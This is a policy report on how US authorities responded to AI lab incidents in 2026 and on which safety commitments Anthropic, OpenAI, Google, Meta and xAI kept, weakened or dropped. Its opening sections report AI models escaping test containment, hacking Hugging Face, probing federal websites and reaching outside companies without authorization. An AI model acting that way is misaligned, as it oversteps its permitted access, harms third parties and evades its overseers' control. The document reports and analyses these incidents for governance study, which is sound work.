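
### When models escaped

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*). The intrusion apparently began several days before OpenAI noticed it, according to a letter from House Democrats published by Representative Casar's office. The intrusion harmed another company, whereas Anthropic said it knew of no harm from the method that triggered the June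 order.

The White House's public response was mild. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) cites an official as saying that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Trump said the government was "looking at controls" but that he did not want to restrict the companies and fall behind China. He added, "I know many of these people," but he was talking about the industry in general, so the remark does not show that he was protecting OpenAI. The government may have done more in private. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that officials were working with companies on undisclosed safety measures.

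*OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20 through a gap in its network filtering. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents had found developer keys for Education Department data, and had taken public information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

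OpenAI paused training on its own initiative. The SEC said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information, and the Education Department found no sign of damage to its website. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Anthropic received similar leniency, which weakens the suggestion that these responses favored a well-connected lab. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. Representative Lieu's office calls the two labs' incidents "markedly different", because OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, while an outside vendor mistakenly gave Claude access. Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures, according to LawAI (2026), a research institute on AI law. The federal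 government announced no order like Lutnick's against any of the three.

Officials looking for another reason to punish Anthropic could have used those three break-ins. But Anthropic had already settled with Commerce, so the officials' restraint does not show how they would have reacted in the spring.

A gap in the law may also explain why they did not act. Export controls apply to what a company supplies to others, and these models escaped during internal tests. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, a House Democrat and a House Republican proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal officials order a dangerous model shut down. The sponsors evidently doubted that existing law was enough. But Lutnick's order also stretched the law, so legal limits are only a partial explanation.

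### Pressure from Congress and the states

Other officials, including Republicans, pressed OpenAI harder than the White House did. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company on the letterhead of Iowa's Brenna Bird, a Republican. They faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly requested a briefing from OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. His letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while".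 Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with sixteen questions and a deadline.

None of this is an enforcement action. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that Hawley's questions are not a subpoena and that such letters often produce little. Still, good relations with the president evidently do not protect a lab from scrutiny by other members of his party. Similarly, the SEC studies found that the lawyer in charge of a case could matter as much as the party in power.

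### Grok and the neutrality rule

The clearest sign of leniency toward a connected lab concerns xAI. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies that the language models they buy must be truthful and politically neutral. Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that didn't meet these requirements were "pretty harsh".

Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that Grok plainly falls short. A coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, warned the budget office that Grok had repeated a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust deniers' talking points. Authorities in Europe opened an investigation of xAI, and some in Asia took Grok off the market. The US government kept expanding its use of Grok, including on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil,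 which more than 3 million people can use.

Musk's relationship with Trump could explain this, and Public Citizen's count of politically connected corporations whose federal cases stopped includes SpaceX, which has since merged with xAI. But the rule is lenient toward every supplier. It lets companies evaluate their own models and requires agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, at 42 cents per agency, before the rule took effect. OpenAI, Google and Meta also had federal agreements by then. Showing favoritism would require a case in which the government dropped another lab's model for similar output. The February ban on Claude is not a close comparison, because that dispute was about contract terms, not biased answers.

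### Favoritism, risk, law or chance

| Conduct | Company | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported way past the safeguards of a released model, June 2026 | Anthropic | Commerce Department | Order; both models offline for 18 days; power to reimpose controls |
| Planned release of a model with similar abilities, June | OpenAI | White House | Request to limit the release; OpenAI agreed |
| Plans to share models with British testers, September | OpenAI and Anthropic | White House | Same request to both |
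| Models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | White House, Congress, state attorneys general | Monitoring, letters and proposed laws; no federal order announced |
| Models accessed three outside companies during tests, from April | Anthropic | Federal government | No order announced |
| Agents exceeded instructions on federal websites; research model escaped, September | OpenAI | White House and affected agencies | Agencies reported no harm; Trump declined to slow development |
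| Biased and false output despite the neutrality rule | xAI | White House budget office and purchasing agencies | Federal use expanded |

Only one of these seven cases led to a formal order. Officials picking one of the five American labs at random would have had a 20 percent chance of choosing Anthropic. If only Anthropic and OpenAI had models this good at hacking in June, the chance rises to 50 percent. An order against the lab with the worst political relations is therefore weak evidence that politics caused it. Luck also played a part, because Jassy happened to have a White House call scheduled that week.

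Differences in risk explain fairly well which models the government restricted. It limited the two most capable new models within two weeks of each other, although one came from a lab it had blacklisted and the other from a lab whose chief executive had donated to the inauguration. Risk explains the later cases less well, because OpenAI's models did real damage in July but officials announced no restrictions.

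Politics better explains how officials treated Anthropic. A government that trusted the company more might have given it a week to fix the problem, and Lutnick might not have aimed to take the models offline for everyone. But the distrust had causes besides Anthropic's political views, including the dispute over who could use Mythos. Favoritism could also explain Grok's continued use, but a weak rule could explain it just as well.

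Anthropic's warnings that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the general public probably made its position worse, because they gave officials reason to treat any hole in Fable 5's safeguards as serious. A Washington policy expert told Fox Business that a company that leads the conversation on AI safety should expect a tough response if it then seems slow to fix a safety problem. The government had punished Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen its limits on military use, and in June it made the company tighten its safeguards against hacking. A lab therefore could not have pleased the administration simply by weakening its safety commitments.

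## Which safety commitments have the labs kept, weakened or dropped?

Several labs loosened their safety commitments in 2025 and 2026, including some that were on good terms with the White House. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival took fewer precautions, and Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause training when its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI and Anthropic also took on new commitments, mostly in 2026. As Rost points out, voluntary commitments like these are what govern the most capable AI systems.

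### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched dangerous abilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon had to meet ASL-3. That level includes filters against misuse and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

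In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security. As a last resort, it would withdraw a released model or delete the weights.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to make an exception and lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

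Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten on February 24, made this exception close to the rule. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, which could dramatically speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match their ability to contain that risk before going ahead.

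Suppose instead that Anthropic and two rivals are level, and one rival is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. Anthropic would also be most likely to lose customers by pausing in this case. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but the company does not promise to do so.

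Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave unclear results, and stronger models appeared before the studies ended. Second, it said some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Third, it cited "an anti-regulatory political climate". Semafor reported that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

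*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update to the policy yet. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In Anthropic's defense, the old policy let the board change it, and no model had yet forced a pause. The company put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, as it had promised.

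But the timing also supports the critics. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic gave up most of this one before it reached that point. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would not by itself have required a pause, but Anthropic was getting closer to stricter requirements.

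### Smaller changes to the same policy

Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. It also admitted that its latest round had finished three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

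In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to cover. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excludes any employee with regular access to systems that handle the model weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger was a method that let many users get past the safeguards.

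The February 2026 rewrite also dropped a promise to notify the US government whenever a model needed more than the basic ASL-2 protections. Anthropic made a similar promise that June, pledging early access and prompt warnings to the government while trying to get Fable 5 back online.

The same rewrite added new duties. Anthropic must now publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, an outside reviewer must see the full text and publish an assessment. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because rivals' models are just as risky, its board and the trust that protects its safety mission must both approve.

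Later edits both strengthened and weakened the commitments. In April 2026, the trust gained the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

Some of these duties now apply. In the July version, a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic observes AI doubling the pace of AI progress, or expects it to. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The July version therefore requires outside review of any risk report with significant redactions.

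### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second on April 15, 2025. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two danger levels. A model reaches the High level if, for example, it could help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, which covers entirely new kinds of threat, OpenAI must have safeguards during development too.

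In the new version, OpenAI also wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

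These conditions are stricter than the ones in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which did not require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than the careless developer. But both companies would decide for themselves whether the conditions had been met. If every lab had such a clause, one careless release could lower safeguards across the industry, even if the other labs kept theirs slightly stronger than those of the worst lab.

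OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a category it had to track. It now limits the framework to severe harms, meaning the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit that definition, and that the company could address it by banning political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) described the change as a move from mandatory testing for disinformation risks to voluntary consideration.

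New laws brought back part of this commitment. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers "harmful manipulation", to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It works alongside the Preparedness Framework, which remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI can edit both documents, but it can't change the laws that the newer one was written to meet.

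### Google, Meta and xAI

In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the list on February 4, 2025. Its new principles instead call for human oversight and due diligence, in line with international law and human rights. Google executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

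Google DeepMind issued the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework the same day. The first, from May 2024, had introduced tests for dangerous abilities and matching safeguards. In the second, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, the company said its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta published its first framework on February 3, 2025, and promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. xAI published a draft a week later and said a revised version would follow within three months, but did not release one until August.

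All three companies had agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. That deadline explains the timing of the publications better than the change of president does, but it doesn't explain why Google dropped its weapons pledge.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The paper also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

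OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company also moved resources to safety work.

It is unclear whether pausing one large run fully kept the promise. The promise was to halt all further development, but the evidence about Astra was only preliminary, so the duty to halt may not have applied yet. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it was still working on the new version when the evidence about Astra arrived.

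The second pause began on September 20, after a research model escaped its training environment, and ended on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, which is the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they were not yet a commitment.

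OpenAI then turned some of this into rules for itself, which only it enforces. In October it stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

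### Evaluators inside the labs, and a draft from Microsoft

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access in the autumn of 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

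These arrangements address the problem with Larkfield, the invented lab that left its promise on its website but came to follow it less closely. An evaluator working inside a company can notice such a change. But the evaluators can't stop a release, and neither company was required to invite them.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. It would require a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

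### The changes against the political calendar

Most of these changes happened close to some political event.

| Date | Change | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic tests less often | Three weeks before the presidential election |
| February 4, 2025 | Google drops its weapons pledge | 15 days after Trump's inauguration |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | 12 weeks after the inauguration |
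| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic narrows its promise to pause | The day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI pauses a training run | Two weeks after the state attorneys general's letter |
| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI proposes safety documentation | The day before the White House safety accord |

The date of Anthropic's rewrite is the most striking coincidence, but probably the least meaningful. Anthropic published the rewrite with a roadmap of safety goals and a first risk report, which it could not have prepared in a day. The rewrite also did not change the two limits on military use, and two days later Anthropic refused to give them up. The company could still have been responding to months of earlier pressure, but the date is weak evidence of that.

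So many political events occurred in this period that almost any policy change would fall near one. Anthropic's October 2024 change is a useful check on political explanations, because it loosened the company's policy under a president who favored AI safety rules.

### How well companies kept their White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of whether companies kept their promises. It covers the eight pledges that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the Biden administration starting in July 2023. xAI was not one of the 16.

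Wang and colleagues split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. A company scored a point for each question on which it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
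| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic comes from a single question, so it means little given that the researchers initially disagreed on one answer in four. The gap between the leading labs and the average company is much larger.

Scores also varied widely by pledge. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on marking AI-generated images and audio, though some received full credit only because they make neither. They averaged 34.4 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

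The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure is probably right, because eleven companies scored zero on the three questions and none of the other five got all three, so the average can't be higher than 20.8 percent.

A low score may just mean that a company disclosed little, and companies have good reasons not to publish security details. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. More importantly for the question of politics, the data end three weeks before Trump returned to office, so they don't show whether companies continued to act on the pledges after the administration that had asked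 for them left.

### The latest company rankings

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and the best marks in five of six areas, including governance. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France all received failing grades.

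The Future of Life Institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, so its grades reflect its own priorities. The grades also compare companies with one another, so a lab can weaken an important commitment and still come first, as Anthropic did five months after it narrowed its promise to pause.

### Coding the commitments

The table at the end codes each commitment with the following rules. Each row covers one promise by one company.

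- **Kept:** The promise came due or survived a revision with its demands intact, and no public evidence shows that the company broke it.
- **Weakened:** A version of the promise remains, but it covers fewer cases, sets a lower standard or allows a new exception.
- **Dropped:** No version remained in the company's published policies after the change.
- **Added:** The company took on a new duty, whether by choice or because a law required it.

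If a revision loosened one promise and tightened another, the table lists each change in its own row. A promise that a company dropped and later restored also gets a separate row for its return. The table excludes goals, drafts and statements that a company may do something, so it leaves out Anthropic's roadmap and Microsoft's code. It also omits the White House pledges, because Wang and colleagues measured what companies had disclosed by one date, not how their promises changed.

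The last column shows what each promise restricts. "Government use" means the promise forbids something a government customer might want. "Release" means the company must hold back training or release, or first complete tests or safeguards. "Disclosure" means the company only has to share information or let others find it. If more than one label fits, the first in that order applies.

Two classifications are debatable. Anthropic's promise to pause counts as weakened because the company still promises to delay in two situations, but someone who treated the unilateral pause as a separate promise would call that promise dropped. OpenAI's promise to halt counts as kept because the company paused a major run and the evidence about Astra was preliminary. Anthropic has the most rows partly because it publishes a log of its changes, so the number of rows is a poor measure of a company's reliability.

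| Company | Commitment | Date | Code | Restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | February 2025 | Dropped | Government use |
| Anthropic | Two limits on military use | February 2026 | Kept | Government use |
| Anthropic | Full tests every three months | October 2024 | Weakened | Release |
| Anthropic | Define each level's tests in advance | March 2025 | Dropped | Release |
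| Anthropic | Apply ASL-3 safeguards when needed | May 2025 | Kept | Release |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 security against insiders | May 2025 | Weakened | Release |
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready | February 2026 | Weakened | Release |
| OpenAI | Track persuasion risks | April 2025 | Dropped | Release |
| OpenAI | Keep safeguards whatever rivals do | April 2025 | Weakened | Release |
| OpenAI | Assess and reduce harmful manipulation | May 2026 | Added | Release |
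| OpenAI | Halt development at the Critical level | August 2026 | Kept | Release |
| OpenAI | No internet access in frontier training | October 2026 | Added | Release |
| OpenAI | Reviews before staff use and release | November 2026 | Added | Release |
| Google DeepMind | First safety framework | May 2024 | Added | Release |
| Meta | First safety framework | February 2025 | Added | Release |
| xAI | First full safety framework | August 2025 | Added | Release |
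| Anthropic | Notify the US government of riskier models | February 2026 | Dropped | Disclosure |
| Anthropic | No contracts that stop staff raising safety concerns | February 2026 | Kept | Disclosure |
| Anthropic | Regular public risk reports | February 2026 | Added | Disclosure |
| Anthropic | Outside review of some risk reports | February 2026 | Added | Disclosure |
| Anthropic | Complete risk reports for all cleared staff | July 2026 | Weakened | Disclosure |
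| Anthropic | Evaluators inside the company | October 2026 | Added | Disclosure |
| OpenAI | Evaluators inside the company | November 2026 | Added | Disclosure |

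## Does political strategy predict which commitments survive?

A lab's political strategy has so far been a poor predictor of which of its safety commitments survive. Among the existing promises coded since Trump took office in January 2025, OpenAI weakened or dropped two of three and Anthropic five of eight, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. Competition and new evidence about risk explain more of the changes. One possible reason, based on a simple model, is that good relations with a government can make some promises easier to keep and others easier to break.

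### What a promise is worth and what it costs

Suppose a lab treats a safety commitment as a business decision. It keeps the commitment if

*V > (fall in the chance of contracts × their value) + (rise in the chance of punishment × its cost)*

V is what keeping the commitment is worth in customers, staff, reputation and legal safety, minus ordinary costs such as delay and computing power. Those costs can be large. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models needs about 20 percent more computing power. That would add $200 million to a $1 billion training run, as much as Anthropic's Pentagon contract could have been worth.

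Some evidence suggests that customers and staff care about limits on military use. The Next Web's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the usual rate and Claude rose to the top of the US App Store. The usual rate may be very low, so this doesn't show how many customers OpenAI lost. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

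Two hypothetical labs each value a limit on military use at $150 million. A contract would bring either lab $200 million in profit, and a punishment such as blacklisting would cost it $2 billion.

| | Favored lab | Disfavored lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the contract without the limit | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of the contract with the limit | 70% | 20% |
| Expected contract loss | $40 million | $80 million |
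| Chance of punishment without the limit | 0% | 5% |
| Chance of punishment with the limit | 1% | 15% |
| Expected punishment loss | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total loss from keeping the limit | $60 million | $280 million |
| Decision | Keep | Drop |

The possible punishment matters more to the disfavored lab than the contract does. Anthropic was in a similar position in February 2026. It had at most about $133 million in Pentagon revenue left to lose. If it also saw a 50% chance of a punishment that would cost it $2 billion in revenue, refusing the Pentagon had an expected cost of more than $1.1 billion. Anthropic still refused, perhaps because its leaders valued the limits very highly, expected the courts to protect them, or thought the uses were wrong regardless of the cost.

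Nobody can observe V directly, so a researcher can make the model fit almost any single decision after the fact by choosing a suitable value for V. The model is more useful for predicting how labs with different political standing should differ.

### Four effects that pull in different directions

In the example, a favored lab is more likely to keep a limit that officials dislike, for two reasons. Officials want to buy from it anyway, so the limit does little harm to its chance of a contract. They are also more willing to punish a disfavored lab for the same limit, because they already distrust it.

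Protection from enforcement weakens promises that the law backs. Suppose a lab has promised four weeks of testing before each release. The testing earns it $20 million through customers' trust but costs $30 million in delays, and breaking the promise could bring a $100 million fine. A disfavored lab with a 20 percent chance of paying that fine saves an expected $20 million by keeping the promise, so it comes out $10 million ahead. A favored lab with a 5 percent chance saves an expected $5 million, which leaves it $5 million worse off if it keeps the promise, so it stops testing.

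Finally, officials may compel a disfavored lab to add safeguards they want. If adding a safeguard would cut the lab's chance of a $2 billion punishment from 15 to 5 percent, the lab should spend up to $200 million on it. A favored lab that could cut its chance only from 1 percent to zero should spend at most $20 million.

The model predicts that favored labs will keep more limits on government use, break more legally enforceable promises, and add fewer of the safeguards officials demand. It therefore does not predict whether they will be more or less careful overall.

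### Limits on government use

Only two of the coded commitments limit what a government may do with AI, and both outcomes contradicted the prediction. Google, which had given to Trump's inauguration, dropped its weapons pledge, while Anthropic kept its two military limits.

Anthropic did face harsher consequences, as the model predicts, but they didn't change its decision. Its low standing with the administration was also partly a result of that decision, because refusing to drop the limits made relations much worse.

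OpenAI's Pentagon deal fits the idea of secure access better. Before the deal, the company wanted to keep control of its monitoring, have its researchers track how the military used its models, and confine the models to the cloud to keep them out of autonomous weapons. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) predicted that these ideas would meet the same objection as Anthropic's limits, that they gave a private company too much influence over government work. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI that same day. But Altman said the models would be available for all lawful purposes, and The Next Web notes that the terms aren't public, so OpenAI may have received friendlier treatment than Anthropic or may have conceded more.

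Good political relations did not spare OpenAI from pressure. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) uses lawsuit records to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Turner, a former Google employee who campaigned against the company's Pentagon deal, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that it then quietly signed. This is one critic's account, but it suggests that staff opposition was not enough to make Google hold out.

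### Protection and compulsion

If protection from enforcement were important, OpenAI should have loosened a larger share of its promises than Anthropic did. The two companies' shares were nearly the same (two of three and five of eight), and with so few promises, a difference of one would change the comparison.

The timing also counts against the idea. OpenAI loosened both promises in April 2025. Since then it has kept one and added four, while its relations with the White House were good.

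xAI's record fits the idea slightly better. The company let its deadline for a full safety framework pass in May 2025, while Musk was still close to Trump, and published the framework in August, after the two had fallen out in June. Nothing else links the delay to Musk's standing, and companies miss deadlines for many reasons.

Political connections may offer labs little protection for now because the White House has little to enforce. Most of the labs' promises are voluntary, and the American laws that require labs to publish safety frameworks are state laws such as California's SB 53. Allies in the White House can't stop a state attorney general from bringing a case. If Congress replaced the state laws with a single federal one, as OpenAI, Google and Meta want, ties to the administration would matter more.

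The evidence is clearest for compulsion, because Anthropic made its June 2026 promises to the Commerce Department while the government was keeping two of its models off the market. But the White House also got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 by asking rather than ordering. That August, Tucker reported that technology companies were proposing ways to keep their federal contracts while they worked with officials on secret safety measures. So favored labs also add safeguards that the government wants, though the government may not need to threaten them.

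### Two serious counterexamples

Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause training in February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon. But it kept the two limits that officials most wanted removed and dropped its promise to notify the government, which officials had reason to want kept. A company trying to please the Pentagon would probably have done the reverse.

The rewrite was also less of a retreat than it seemed. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, and they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

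OpenAI had the same incentive in the summer of 2026 and did not act on it. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had classified as Critical in cybersecurity, a level that required stronger safeguards. A lab relying on friends in government could have called the evidence inconclusive. OpenAI faced pressure from Congress and the states over the Hugging Face break-in, but the White House had announced no order against it, so favor with the administration cannot explain why the company tightened its rules.

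### Competition

Competition explains the loosened promises better than politics does, because labs with very different political strategies made similar changes. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its safeguards might depend on what other developers did, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals that April. Anthropic had already loosened its policy in October 2024, before Trump's election. Its 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version, from October 2024, extended this to any developer about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

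The companies also give the same explanation. Anthropic attributes its rewrite to a "collective action problem", in which the least careful developers set the pace if the others stop. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for pacing development through joint action by the labs and government intervention. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman asked the labs in November 2026 to agree on shared limits, with safeguards required before each step up. An experiment suggests that the pressure from rivals is real, although blaming them is also convenient for a company that wants to loosen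 a promise anyway. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simulated race based their choices on their opponent's earlier actions, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

Competing firms can sometimes restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses game theory to model when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In one pattern, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance past the safe point, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause when they are slightly past the safe point and race when they are far past it.

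Anthropic's new promise to delay when it has a clear lead closely resembles the leader's behavior, and it applies only while Anthropic keeps that lead.

Politics still affects competition, because a government could remove the advantage of being careless by requiring the same safeguards of every lab. But the anti-regulatory climate that Anthropic cited affects every lab, whatever its political connections, so it can't explain why labs differ in which commitments they keep.

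### Risk, structure and the stock market

New evidence about risk explains OpenAI's changes in 2026 better than politics or competition. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described the new measures as part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable, not just a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI had a reason to play down its failure, but both explanations concern risk rather than politics.

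Game theory suggests why greater risk might make labs more willing to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide how capable its models are.

Experience can also lead a lab to loosen a promise. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost. For higher standards, it cites a report by the research institute RAND, which judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". If no lab can keep a promise, that promise may fail regardless of which government is in power.

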